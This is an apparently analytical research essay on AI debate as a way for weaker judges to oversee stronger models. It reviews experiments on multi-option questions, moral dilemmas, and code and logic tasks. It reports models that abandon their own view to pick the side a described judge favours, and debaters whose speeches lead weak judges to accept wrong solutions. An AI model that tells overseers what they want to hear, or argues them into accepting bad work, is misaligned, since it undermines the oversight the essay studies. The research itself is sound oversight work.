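Reducing a question to two options can make it easier, depending on which wrong option is kept. Suppose a judge can rule out two of three wrong options unaided, but can't decide between the third and the truth. The judge would be right half the time on the full question, and also half the time if the experimenter keeps the tempting wrong option. If the experimenter chooses at random which wrong option to keep, the judge would be right 83 per cent of the time, because two times in three the remaining wrong option is one the judge can rule out.

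An experimenter without the answer key could pick two of the k options at random. The chance that the pair includes the correct answer is 2/k, which is 50 per cent with four options and 20 per cent with ten. Even a perfect judge couldn't be right more often than that if it had to choose one of the two. Debating every pair would guarantee that someone defends the correct answer, but it takes 6 debates for four options and 45 for ten, and both sides would be wrong in 3 of the 6 and 36 of the 45.

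### When two experts choose their own answers

Sincere experts do better than random selection because they tend to choose correct answers. Suppose that each is right with probability p, that their errors are independent, and that a mistaken expert is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong options. They can disagree in two ways:

- One is right and the other wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p).
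- Both are wrong and they choose different answers, with probability (1 − p)² × (k − 2)/(k − 1).

The last factor is the chance that the second expert avoids the wrong answer the first one chose. With four options and 70 per cent accuracy, the probability that exactly one expert is right is 0.42, and the probability that they choose different wrong answers is 0.06. The experts therefore disagree on 48 per cent of the questions, and one of them is right in 87.5 per cent of those disagreements (0.42/0.48).

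| Options | Each expert is right | They disagree | One is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 42% | 100% |
| 4 | 70% | 48% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 40% | 48% | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 60% |

With two options, k − 2 is zero and every disagreement includes the right answer. Most of the drop in that share comes from moving beyond two options. Going from four to ten lowers it by only a few more points, and even with an unlimited number of options, one of two experts with 70 per cent accuracy would be right in 82 per cent of their disagreements. The experts' accuracy matters more. If they do no better than guessing, p is 1/k and the formula gives 2/k, the same as picking two answers at random.

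This is a problem for oversight because a judge most needs help on questions that experts find difficult, and those are the questions on which both debaters are more likely to be defending wrong answers.

### What shared mistakes change

Two models can share mistakes by failing on the same questions and by choosing the same wrong answer when they fail. These have opposite effects on a debate. Let c again be the probability that both experts are wrong, and s the probability that they give the same answer when both are wrong. If each is right with probability p, the chance that a disagreement includes the truth is

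2(1 − p − c) / [2(1 − p − c) + c(1 − s)].

Raising c leaves fewer questions on which exactly one expert is right, so disagreements include the right answer less often. Raising s turns some debates between two wrong answers into agreements, which makes the remaining debates look better because a larger share of them include the right answer.

There is good evidence for both kinds of sharing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. On another dataset, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation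 of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting errors partly reflect events that nobody could have foreseen, so that figure doesn't carry over directly to exam questions, but it suggests that different companies' models tend to make similar errors.

The next table shows the effect on four-option questions when each expert is right 70 per cent of the time. The 15 per cent figure is invented to illustrate experts who are often wrong on the same questions.

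| Both wrong (c) | Same answer when both wrong (s) | They disagree | One is right when they disagree | Both give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent) | 33% (random) | 48% | 87.5% | 3% |
| 9% | 60% | 46% | 92% | 5% |
| 15% | 33% | 40% | 75% | 5% |
| 15% | 60% | 36% | 83% | 9% |

In the bottom row, the share of debates that include the true answer is almost as high as with independent experts. But the experts agree on a wrong answer three times as often, and a judge who hears only disagreements never reviews those cases. The share of debates that include the true answer is therefore a poor measure of safety.

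### What a refutation leaves open

In a debate between two answers, X and Y, that cover every possibility, disproving one proves the other. If the judge starts at even odds and learns for certain that X is wrong, its confidence in Y should rise from 50 to 100 per cent. With four equally likely options, ruling out X should raise its confidence in Y only from 25 to 33 per cent, and with ten, only from 10 to 11 per cent. A judge that treats the four-option case like the two-option one will be far too confident in Y.

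In experiments with only two possible answers, a judge can choose one by rejecting the other. A debater with the correct answer can therefore win without giving any reason for it. High accuracy in these experiments may depend partly on such elimination, which would mislead the judge once both debaters could be wrong.

Refuting an argument also doesn't refute the answer it supports, even when there are only two possible answers. Someone might argue that 91 isn't prime because no number ending in 1 is prime. That argument is wrong, since 11 is prime, but 91 still isn't prime, because it equals 7 × 13.

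The 2018 rules can make a loss weaker evidence that the losing answer is wrong. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. This keeps debates short and gives a debater with the right answer a strong reason to leave out weak arguments. But a debater that hasn't learned to do that may lose because it argued carelessly, even if its answer is right. Irving and colleagues accept that punishing a misleading statement may leave the original question unanswered. They also see a difficulty with cases built from several pieces of weak evidence, and suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

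### Arguing only that the answer is wrong

The simplest remedy is to have one debater defend answer A and the other argue for "not A". These two claims cover every possibility, however many answers the question has, and the debate requires neither a list of options nor an answer key. Kenton and colleagues used this form of proposer-critic debate in their 2026 training experiment, on competition-style mathematics questions without multiple-choice options. Their judge ruled on whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning, so a critic who found a mistake in the working still had to show that the answer was wrong.

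When the critic succeeds, the judge knows that A is wrong but not which other answer is right. The developer could hold one such debate for each option, but this gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. If the judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one wrong answer on 27 per cent of four-option questions and 61 per cent of ten-option questions. This format is better for checking an answer that a model has already given than for finding one.

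A critic that must always argue "not A" also has an assigned side, and will often attack an answer it would have given itself. Letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but then no one challenges a mistake that both debaters make.

### Naming the strongest rival

A critic can defend the alternative most likely to beat A rather than only reject A. The committed liar in the digit experiment in effect did this, because the team tried all nine lies and counted only the most successful one. If A beats its strongest rival, it would presumably have beaten the weaker ones too, so one debate can replace k − 1 debates.

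A defeat is less informative. If B beats A, the judge knows only that B is more convincing than A, not whether B would beat its own strongest rival. The developer can make B the answer to defend and repeat the process until the defended answer wins. This may never happen if the judge's preferences are circular, with B beating A, C beating B and A beating C.

The strongest rival to answer A is the one the judge can most easily be persuaded to accept, which may not be the correct answer. If A is wrong, an opponent who wants to win might defend a second wrong answer instead of a truth that is hard to explain. A sincere opponent would defend whatever it believes, but if it believes A, the developer has to assign it a rival.

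### A debater for every answer

Giving every option its own debater guarantees that someone defends the correct answer, as long as it is among the options. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, using English reading exams for Chinese students with three or four options per question. Each debater was a program that picked sentences from the passage to make a judge more confident in its assigned answer. The debaters couldn't write arguments of their own.

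In the free-for-all format, all the programs added sentences to a single pool. People read this pool, about a fifth of the passage, and answered the questions. The table gives their accuracy with the best program for each exam.

| What people read | Four options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
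| Sentences from competing programs | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Whole passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

Most of the improvement came simply from reading relevant sentences. Picking sentences that resembled the question, without arguing for any answer, worked nearly as well as the best competing programs and better than some of the others. Still, the programs were much more convincing when they supported the right answer. On the four-option exams, people who saw one sentence from one of the better programs chose the answer it supported 75 per cent of the time if that answer was right and 31 per cent if it was wrong.

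Perez and colleagues also ran a round robin with a neural network as the judge. Two programs at a time supplied the evidence, and each answer's score was its average probability over all its rounds. The judge could assign probability to options that neither program was defending, so it didn't have to favour either answer when both were wrong. In early tests the round robin worked better than the free-for-all. A judge trained on short passages scored 44.1 per cent when it read long ones in full, and up to 50.2 per cent when it read only the sentences the competing programs supplied.

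In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), groups of three, five or seven language models chose their own answers to questions with up to ten options and debated them. If all the debaters agreed after one round, their answer stood. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini scored each argument out of 40 for qualities such as evidence and logic, and averaged the scores of the debaters behind each answer. Because the scores were averaged, one debater with a good argument could beat a majority with weaker ones. If the same answer had the highest average again after a second round, it won. Otherwise, a majority vote generally decided the answer.

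This method reached 67.2 per cent on four-option questions with three copies of a small model, Phi-4-mini, a clear improvement on one copy answering alone. But GPT-5-mini was much stronger than the small models it judged, so some of the improvement may come from its own knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that a weak judge could manage a many-sided debate between experts. Motger and colleagues found a single judge in 38 per cent of the multi-agent approaches they surveyed, but such a judge seldom represents a weaker supervisor.

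Adding debaters also creates problems. If ten debaters each defend a different answer and get equal space, nine tenths of what the judge reads supports wrong answers. Each debater also has less incentive to refute a wrong answer than in a two-sided debate, because they would share the benefit with eight rivals and may prefer to leave the work to them. Irving and colleagues note that the theory of games with more than two players is harder, and that the most impressive results from training models against themselves came from two-player games.

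*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) offers a way to think about how much evidence each side should have to produce. Its theory covers two debaters and two courses of action. In its example, a politician asks two economists for historical cases in which raising the minimum wage helped or hurt productivity. One economist has 32 cases to draw on and the other has 8, but both can easily supply four, so the politician can't tell who has more by counting what they submit. The politician can instead rank all possible submissions at random, announce the ranking, and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with more cases has more submissions to choose from, and so will usually win.

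If each economist submits one case, the wrong side wins 8/40, or 20 per cent, of the time. If each submits four, the economist with more cases can choose from 35,960 combinations and the other from only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic works with more than two answers. If there are nine wrong answers with 8 separate cases each, the right answer would win only 31 per cent of the time on single cases but 98 per cent on sets of four. This assumes that the judge can check every case and that the right answer has the most evidence, which may not hold when a wrong answer is clever.

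### Elimination rounds

A knockout tournament needs fewer debates than a round robin because each debate eliminates an answer. Four answers take 3 debates and ten take 9. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses this structure to choose among several solutions sampled from one model. In each match, a set of verifiers compares two solutions on different aspects, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, and the solution that more verifiers prefer advances. This isn't debate, because the solutions don't have advocates, but a developer could replace each comparison with a debate.

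In a knockout tournament, the correct answer has to win every round. If the judge picks it 88 per cent of the time, as people did in Khan and colleagues' debates, it survives two rounds with probability 0.88², or 77 per cent, and three rounds with probability 68 per cent. Those debates used the most tempting wrong answers, so early rounds against weaker ones should go better. But a single mistake eliminates the correct answer, and repeating the debate won't help if the judge would make the same mistake again. In a round robin, the correct answer can lose one debate and still have the best record.

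Khan and colleagues ranked debaters with a Swiss-style tournament, in which nobody is eliminated after one loss and the number of matches grows much more slowly than the number of possible pairs. The same format could rank answers.

### Letting the judge reject both

All of these tournaments assume that the correct answer is on the list. When two experts propose answers freely, both may be wrong, and a judge who has to pick a winner will then endorse a mistake. Two independent experts who are each right 40 per cent of the time on four-option questions will both be wrong in a third of their debates. Adhikari and Lapata's judge could choose a third option on multiple-choice questions, and Elasky and Nakasako's could reject both solutions.

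Letting the judge reject both answers makes its task harder. A judge choosing between two answers only needs to know which is better supported, and it may notice that one solution is worse even when it can't solve the problem itself. If it can reject both, it also has to decide whether the better one is good enough, which brings back much of the difficulty that debate was supposed to remove. It will reject correct answers if it is too cautious and accept the better-argued of two wrong answers if it is too trusting.

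Rejection also changes the debaters' incentives. If both can lose, defeating the opponent no longer guarantees a win, so each debater has more reason to get its own answer right and less reason to look for flaws in the other's. A developer who wants debaters to expose those flaws has to reward that separately.

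## Debaters whose beliefs were measured first: moral and opinion questions

The AI debate experiments so far all used questions with known correct answers. Carro and colleagues instead chose moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, where no debater could win by knowing the correct answer. They did not need known answers because, in their view, a debater lies only when it argues against what it believes. They therefore measured each model's beliefs before any debate, then compared how well it argued for and against them.

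### Four models' opinions

The team began with 300 questions from three collections: 200 scenarios with two possible actions from MoralChoice, 50 dilemmas from cognitive science papers from MoCa, and 50 contentious questions from BeRDS, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

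In one scenario, the model plays a scientist whose invention the military will probably use for mass destruction, and it must decide whether to keep working on the project. The prompt required a clear stance in at most 50 words. When the questions were repeated and reworded, no model changed its answer on 145 of them.

The team also measured how much each model's replies varied when it answered the same question six times. The measure was entropy,

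−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of replies in each of three categories: one action, the other action, or no clear answer. Entropy is 0 if all six replies agree and can't exceed log 3, or about 1.10. The averages ran from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for o3. A single odd reply out of six gives 0.45, so GPT-4o's average of 0.0124 is what we would expect if it wavered once on four of the 145 questions and never on the others.

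The models' answers were therefore very stable, but a stable answer isn't necessarily a strong conviction. The prompt ruled out neutrality, and a model that would otherwise answer "it depends" may still pick the same side every time. Some of the questions were also hardly dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a large bribe or whether a personal trainer should lie about their qualifications. Discarding every question on which any model wavered probably raised the share of these easy questions.

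A model's moral opinions can also depend on the role it is playing. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* gave models personas that differed in age, ideology, personality and other traits, and found that these changed the models' initial positions on a set of 131 relationship dilemmas. Carro and colleagues measured each model's default answers, which may differ from those it would give with a persona.

### Choosing the side the judge will like

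Before each consultancy and each debate in which the speakers took turns, the team let one model choose which side to defend. In the prompt, they told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win the game, and they described the judge in a way meant to conflict with the model's own belief. For a model that put doing one's duty above retribution, for example, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

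The models often abandoned their own view and chose the side they expected the judge to favour, but they rarely did so when asked the same question without a description of the judge. The difference was highly significant in both debate and consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, where they would face no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

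The prompt had told the models to win, and choosing the side the judge already favours is a sensible way to do that. Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, which usually means telling people what they want to hear. But the switch doesn't show that a model changed its mind, or that it would have misled someone who simply asked for its opinion.

It does matter for what a judge can learn from an expert's choice of side. On a factual question with two answers, X and Y, the sincere choice of an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time is worth odds of 4:1. Now suppose that the judge is known to lean towards X, and that half the time when the expert believes Y, it defends X anyway. It will defend X with probability

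- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if X is right
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if Y is right

The odds on X are then only 1.5:1. But if the expert defends Y, the odds on Y are still 4:1, because it would contradict the judge only if it believed Y. An expert that tries to please the judge is much less informative when it agrees with the judge than when it disagrees. If it always switches to the judge's side, the judge learns nothing from its choice.

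A debater that chooses its own side may not choose sincerely when the goal is to win. Developers who want debaters to argue what they believe should first ask the question without mentioning a judge or a debate, then hold the debater to its answer. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments set the protagonist's side this way, from a direct answer. Hiding the judge's opinions may also work with models without debate training, since these four mostly kept their own view when they knew nothing about the judge.

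### More persuasive in defence of their own view

The judge in the main tests was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model than any of the debaters. Although the debaters might expect a vindictive judge, the team gave Haiku no persona and told it to be objective. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. There were two formats:

- **Simultaneous debate.** In each round, both debaters wrote their arguments without seeing what the other was writing. Every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each debate with the arguments in both orders. This gave 24 verdicts per question.
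- **Sequential debate.** The model that had chosen its side spoke first, and its opponent had to defend the other side. The second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying. Each pair debated every question twice, with each model choosing once, which gave 12 verdicts per question.

The team summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The difference between two debaters' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If their ratings are E₁ and E₂, the first debater should win with probability

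1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings mean even chances, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

| Model | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

In simultaneous debates, o3 was rated 199 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gives it an expected win rate of 76 per cent in debates between the two. It won 80 per cent.

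Carro and colleagues then split each model into two competitors, one arguing for its belief and one arguing against it, and rated them separately. They published these ratings only as charts, which show that every model did better when it defended its own belief. In sequential debates, the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when both defended their beliefs, but it fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against them. GPT-4o also did much worse when it argued against its beliefs. In simultaneous debates, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rating dropped sharply when it argued against its beliefs, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the format.

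Consultants also won more often when they argued positions they believed, whether they chose those positions or were assigned them. Carro and colleagues conclude that their findings support the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

### A judge who may already agree

A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' beliefs. If it also believes that judges shouldn't take bribes, a debater who argues against bribery will usually win, whatever that debater believes.

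The judge's verdicts give good reason to suspect this. For each question, the team calculated the share of verdicts that went to the side the judge picked more often. Even a judge that tossed a coin would pick one side somewhat more often than the other, so the last column shows the average share that coin tosses would produce.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Judge picked the same side | Coin tosses |
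|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The most informative figure is for simultaneous debate, where the judge picked the same side in about 85 per cent of the debates on a question. Every pair of models swapped sides, so a judge who always voted for the more skilful debater would have picked each side exactly half the time. The verdict therefore depended much more on which side a debater had than on how well it argued. Carro and colleagues say that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role, but they did not measure those beliefs, and one side may also have been easier to defend before any reasonable judge.

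Either way, the effect could be large enough to explain the gap in ratings. Suppose that the judge votes for its preferred side 85 per cent of the time, whoever defends it, and that it shares the debaters' belief on 90 per cent of the questions. A debater who defends that belief will win

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78 per cent

of its debates against an opponent who holds the same belief but has to argue against it. That is a gap of about 220 Elo points, even though sincerity has made no difference to the arguments. If the judge shares the debaters' belief on only 60 per cent of the questions, the gap is still about 50 points.

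Swapping sides makes the overall ratings fair, but it doesn't solve this problem, because splitting the results by belief undoes the balance. One group then contains the debates in which a model defended the side it prefers, and the other contains the rest. If the judge also prefers that side, the first group will do better.

The formula for the split ratings compares a model arguing for its belief with an opponent arguing against its own. On a question with only two sides, this requires both models to hold the same belief, so "the side the debater believes" is just the side both models prefer. The four models seem to have agreed on many of the questions. For example, they consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise.

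The published results can't separate the effect of sincerity from the judge's preferences, but an extended experiment could. The simplest way would be to ask the judge each question before the debates and look only at the questions where it disagreed with the debater. If debaters still did better there when defending their own beliefs, the judge's agreement couldn't be the reason.

Another way would be to use questions on which the debaters disagree. If o3 believes X and Claude Sonnet 4 believes Y, the team could have each defend X against the same opponent, such as GPT-4o. Any preference the judge had for X would help both equally. If o3 won more often than its greater overall skill could explain, its belief would be the likely reason.

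The judge's starting opinion also mattered in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where debate improved accuracy by 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7 points for sceptical judges.

The judge's description may also have distorted the comparison. In the sequential debates and consultancies, the opening prompts told the debaters to convince the judge described to them, but the real judge had no such persona. A debater who argued against its own belief may have written its case for a vindictive judge, and its arguments could have failed because the model that read them was even-tempered.

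Even if sincere debaters are more persuasive, we can't tell from this experiment whether that helps a judge find the truth. The questions had no correct answers, so the team could measure only who won. On factual questions, an advantage for sincere debaters would help the judge when the model's belief is true, but would make the model's error more convincing when its belief is false. In the group's October 2026 experiment, the team could check the verdicts against correct answers, but it assigned the debaters' sides.

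### Better-rated arguments that lose

The team also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments in pairs. Each pair came from the same debater, with one argument for its belief and one against it. The team didn't tell GPT-5-chat who had written the arguments or what the writer believed. For each pair, GPT-5-chat picked which argument was more relevant, which was clearer, which was better supported by evidence, and which attacked the opponent less.

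On relevance, clarity and evidence, it surprisingly preferred the arguments that went against the debater's belief. Those arguments were also slightly more aggressive. All these differences were statistically significant, based on 1,740 comparisons in each format (three pairs per model on each question).

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more mental effort and so produces longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like better arguments. They admit that this explanation comes from research on people and may not apply to language models. A more mundane possibility is that the side a model rejects usually needs more defending. A debater arguing against taking a bribe can just point out that it's illegal and corrupt, while one arguing for it has to construct a case.

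These ratings make it harder to believe that debaters won when sincere because they argued better. If they had, GPT-5-chat should have rated their sincere arguments as clearer, more relevant or better supported. It rated them lower, so the judge may have favoured them because it already agreed with them. GPT-5-chat probably shares many of the debaters' moral opinions too, but that would have biased it towards the sincere arguments, so it can't easily explain their lower ratings.

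Still, sincere debaters may have had strengths that the ratings missed. GPT-5-chat compared single turns, but a debater might answer objections better or stay more consistent over three rounds when it believes its position. The comparison also rewarded arguments for citing evidence, which could be false.

### Did speaking second help?

In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second speaker has an advantage because it can respond to its opponent's latest argument, and the opponent can't answer its final speech. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge is biased towards whoever speaks second.

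The way the models chose sides makes this conclusion less secure. Suppose two models share a belief, but both choose the opposite side because they expect the judge to prefer it. Each model speaks first in one of their two debates, so the first speaker defends the chosen side both times. The second speaker defends the side both models believe, which the real judge may believe too.

This could produce an apparent advantage for the second speaker even if the order made no difference. If two models shared every belief, abandoned it together on 60 per cent of the questions and kept it on the rest, and the judge voted for the shared belief 85 per cent of the time, the second speaker would win

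0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57 per cent

of the debates, or about 165 out of 290. An unbiased coin would come up heads that often only about 1 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and the second speaker probably does have some real advantage, but measuring it would require keeping each model on the same side and changing only who speaks first.

The same problem affects the ratings. If models often chose a side they didn't believe, sincere debaters in the sequential format often spoke second, and some of their success may have come from having the last word. Simultaneous debates avoid this, so they provide better evidence that debaters win more often when they argue what they believe, although the judge's own preferences could still be the reason.

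### When the honest answer is "it depends"

Forcing models to take a side may also hide how they would otherwise answer a controversial question. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions on which people disagree, such as whether it is better to have a large social circle or a few close friends. They tested five models in several roles and always allowed a neutral answer. The models often answered that a question was debatable when asked directly, but when copies of the same model debated it and another copy judged, the judge usually picked a winner.

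On controversial questions, neutral results were 35 to 75 percentage points less common in debate than in direct answers, depending on the model. On moral dilemmas, the drop ranged from 3 to 67 points. For a few combinations of model and question type, neutral results were more common in debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they were 49 points more common on ambiguous questions about what a text implies.

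This doesn't show that the debaters had become less neutral, because the experimenters assigned their sides. Radharapu and colleagues measured neutrality in debate by how often the judge called a tie, so the change was in the judge's final verdicts. A judge who has just read two one-sided cases may try to pick the better case rather than decide whether the question has an answer.

The rate of ties depended almost entirely on which model was judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Carro and colleagues also used as their judge, called a tie in only 8 to 11 per cent of debates, whichever model was debating. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62 to 65 per cent. Changing the debaters never moved a judge's rate by more than 7 percentage points. Radharapu and colleagues take this as evidence that judges keep their original stance regardless of the arguments. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a judge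 could call the same number of ties while choosing different winners. Still, the tie rates and the consistent verdicts in Carro and colleagues' experiment together suggest that Haiku readily took a side and was slow to change it.

In early tests with GPT-4o, Radharapu and colleagues also found that the model tended to pick one of the two given answers unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral option. Some of the beliefs that Carro and colleagues measured may therefore be mild preferences that their prompt turned into firm positions. If a model would otherwise call a question debatable, it doesn't sincerely hold either side. A sincere debate would have to let the model argue that the question has no single answer, and let the judge agree.

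## Both debaters free to choose, and both able to lose: code and logic puzzles

A computer can check the answers to programming tasks and logic puzzles, so it is easy to see when a debate has misled the judge. These problems also have so many possible answers that two debaters can easily both be wrong. In two linked experiments from 2026 that used these problems, debaters argued for positions they had reached themselves, and the judge could accept both positions or reject both. Debate usually made the judge less accurate in the February experiment, but in the May experiment it helped with three of the five pairs of models.

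### Two solutions and a judge who can reject both

Elasky and Nakasako ran the February experiment on two collections of problems. BigCodeBench+ is their repaired version of a set of Python programming tasks, where a solution counts as right if it passes automatic tests. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles in which the solver works out, from a few pairs of grids, the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with the weaker Qwen3-4B as judge.

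The experts first wrote their solutions and then made two rounds of speeches, with both sides of a debate writing at the same time. The team compared seven formats:

- **Debate with two proposers.** Each debater defends its own solution, and the judge rules on both.
- **Debate with one proposer.** One debater defends a solution and the other acts as a critic.
- **Consultancy with one or two proposers.** Each expert defends its own solution, with no exchange between experts.
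- **Solutions only, from one or two proposers.** The judge sees no speeches.
- **No help.** The judge solves the problem alone.

This consultancy was open, so it is harder for debate to beat than the randomly assigned consultancy it beat in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tests.

Debate did worse than the matching consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. With two proposers, it significantly lowered the judge's accuracy in six of eight comparisons and never raised it. The worst result came from the GPT-5 models on code. The table shows their false positive rate (the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted) and the judge's accuracy in both-wrong cases, where neither proposer had a correct solution.

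| What the judge read | False positive rate | Accuracy in both-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two solutions only | 30% | not given |
| Two consultants | 39% | 62% |
| Debate | 90% | 11% |

The two columns measure nearly the same thing. When both solutions are wrong, the judge can be right only by rejecting them, and 62 and 39 per cent add up to almost exactly 100, as do 11 and 90. Nearly all the wrong solutions must therefore have come in pairs, as we would expect when the same model writes both. These cases were also a small part of the experiment, since both solutions were right in 82 per cent of the code debates.

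Elasky and Nakasako think the judge sees two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. The judge keeps more of its initial scepticism with consultants, who don't respond to each other.

This can only be part of the explanation. A judge who assumed that one of two solutions must be right would accept one and reject the other, giving a false positive rate of 50 per cent when both were wrong. A rate of 90 per cent means the judge usually accepted both. The team's preliminary analysis found a tendency to call both solutions correct, which fits the figures better. The speeches may have given the judge more plausible reasons to accept each solution.

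In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw only the solutions as when it also read arguments about them. It benefited from seeing a stronger model's answer, but not from reading a defence of it. With the GPT-5 models on code, reading two consultants changed only 4.6 per cent of the verdicts that the judge gave on the solutions alone. Reading a debate changed 21 per cent, and 76 per cent of those changes were for the worse. This lowered the judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

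Debate beat consultancy only when the team had debaters write four versions of each speech and kept the highest-scoring one. On ARC-AGI with one GPT-5 proposer, this raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6 to 80.1 per cent in debate, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0 to 75.0 per cent. Debate also gained more than consultancy with one Qwen proposer on the same puzzles. On code, however, choosing the best speech favoured consultancy by about two points with both model families.

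### Wrong verdicts or wrong tests

The increase in the false positive rate from 30 to 90 per cent may be due more to the tests than to debate. In their May paper, Elasky and colleagues attribute it to mistakes in the benchmark.

One BigCodeBench task, for example, asked for a series with one entry for each day in a range, including the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten, and the judge accepted both solutions, but both failed the test. The debaters and the judge had all read the task correctly, yet the result looks like a case where both debaters were wrong and fooled the judge. Another test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

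Such faults can make debate look worse than consultancy. A debater who explains clearly why its code does what the task asks should persuade the judge to accept it, but if a broken test fails that code, the judge's reasonable decision is scored as a false positive. Some of the consultancy judge's rejections may also have been scored as correct only because an unfounded suspicion happened to agree with a broken test.

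Elasky and Nakasako had already repaired the collection once, after finding 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. The later audit was more thorough and found at least one fault in 646 of the 1,140 original tasks. But the team doesn't report rerunning the February debates on the newly repaired tasks, so we don't know how far the 90 per cent would fall. Faulty code tests also can't explain all 11 of debate's losses, because at least three were on ARC-AGI.

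### A critic who may agree

In the May experiment, Elasky and colleagues kept only the format with one proposer:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic, another copy of the same model, examines it and decides whether to agree.
3. Both make two rounds of speeches, again writing at the same time.
4. The judge decides whether the solution is correct.

The prompts described this as a collaborative review. They told the critic that it would lose if it rejected a correct solution or missed a flaw in a wrong one, and that it should agree with any reasonable solution. Nobody trained the models on these rewards. But the instructions gave the critic no reason to attack a solution it thought was right, so its position should be close to the answer it would give if asked directly.

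The problems were 976 competition programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI. Elasky and colleagues also tried mathematics, but the models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems published in the previous few months. A critic who exposes a bad step in such a solution tells the judge little about whether the answer is right.

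The team measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. The judge's scores on right and wrong solutions are

F1(right) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1(wrong) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 74 per cent of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything is 74 per cent accurate. But it scores 0 on the wrong solutions, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

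The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 compared with open consultancy. The false positive rates are approximate because they are derived from the published error counts, and the sets of problems differed slightly between formats.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | False positive rate, consultancy | False positive rate, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 61% | 33% |
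| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

The gains for the first three pairings are statistically significant. In all three, the judge accepted far fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any additional correct ones. This is useful for training, because a judge who accepts wrong solutions rewards a model for bad work.

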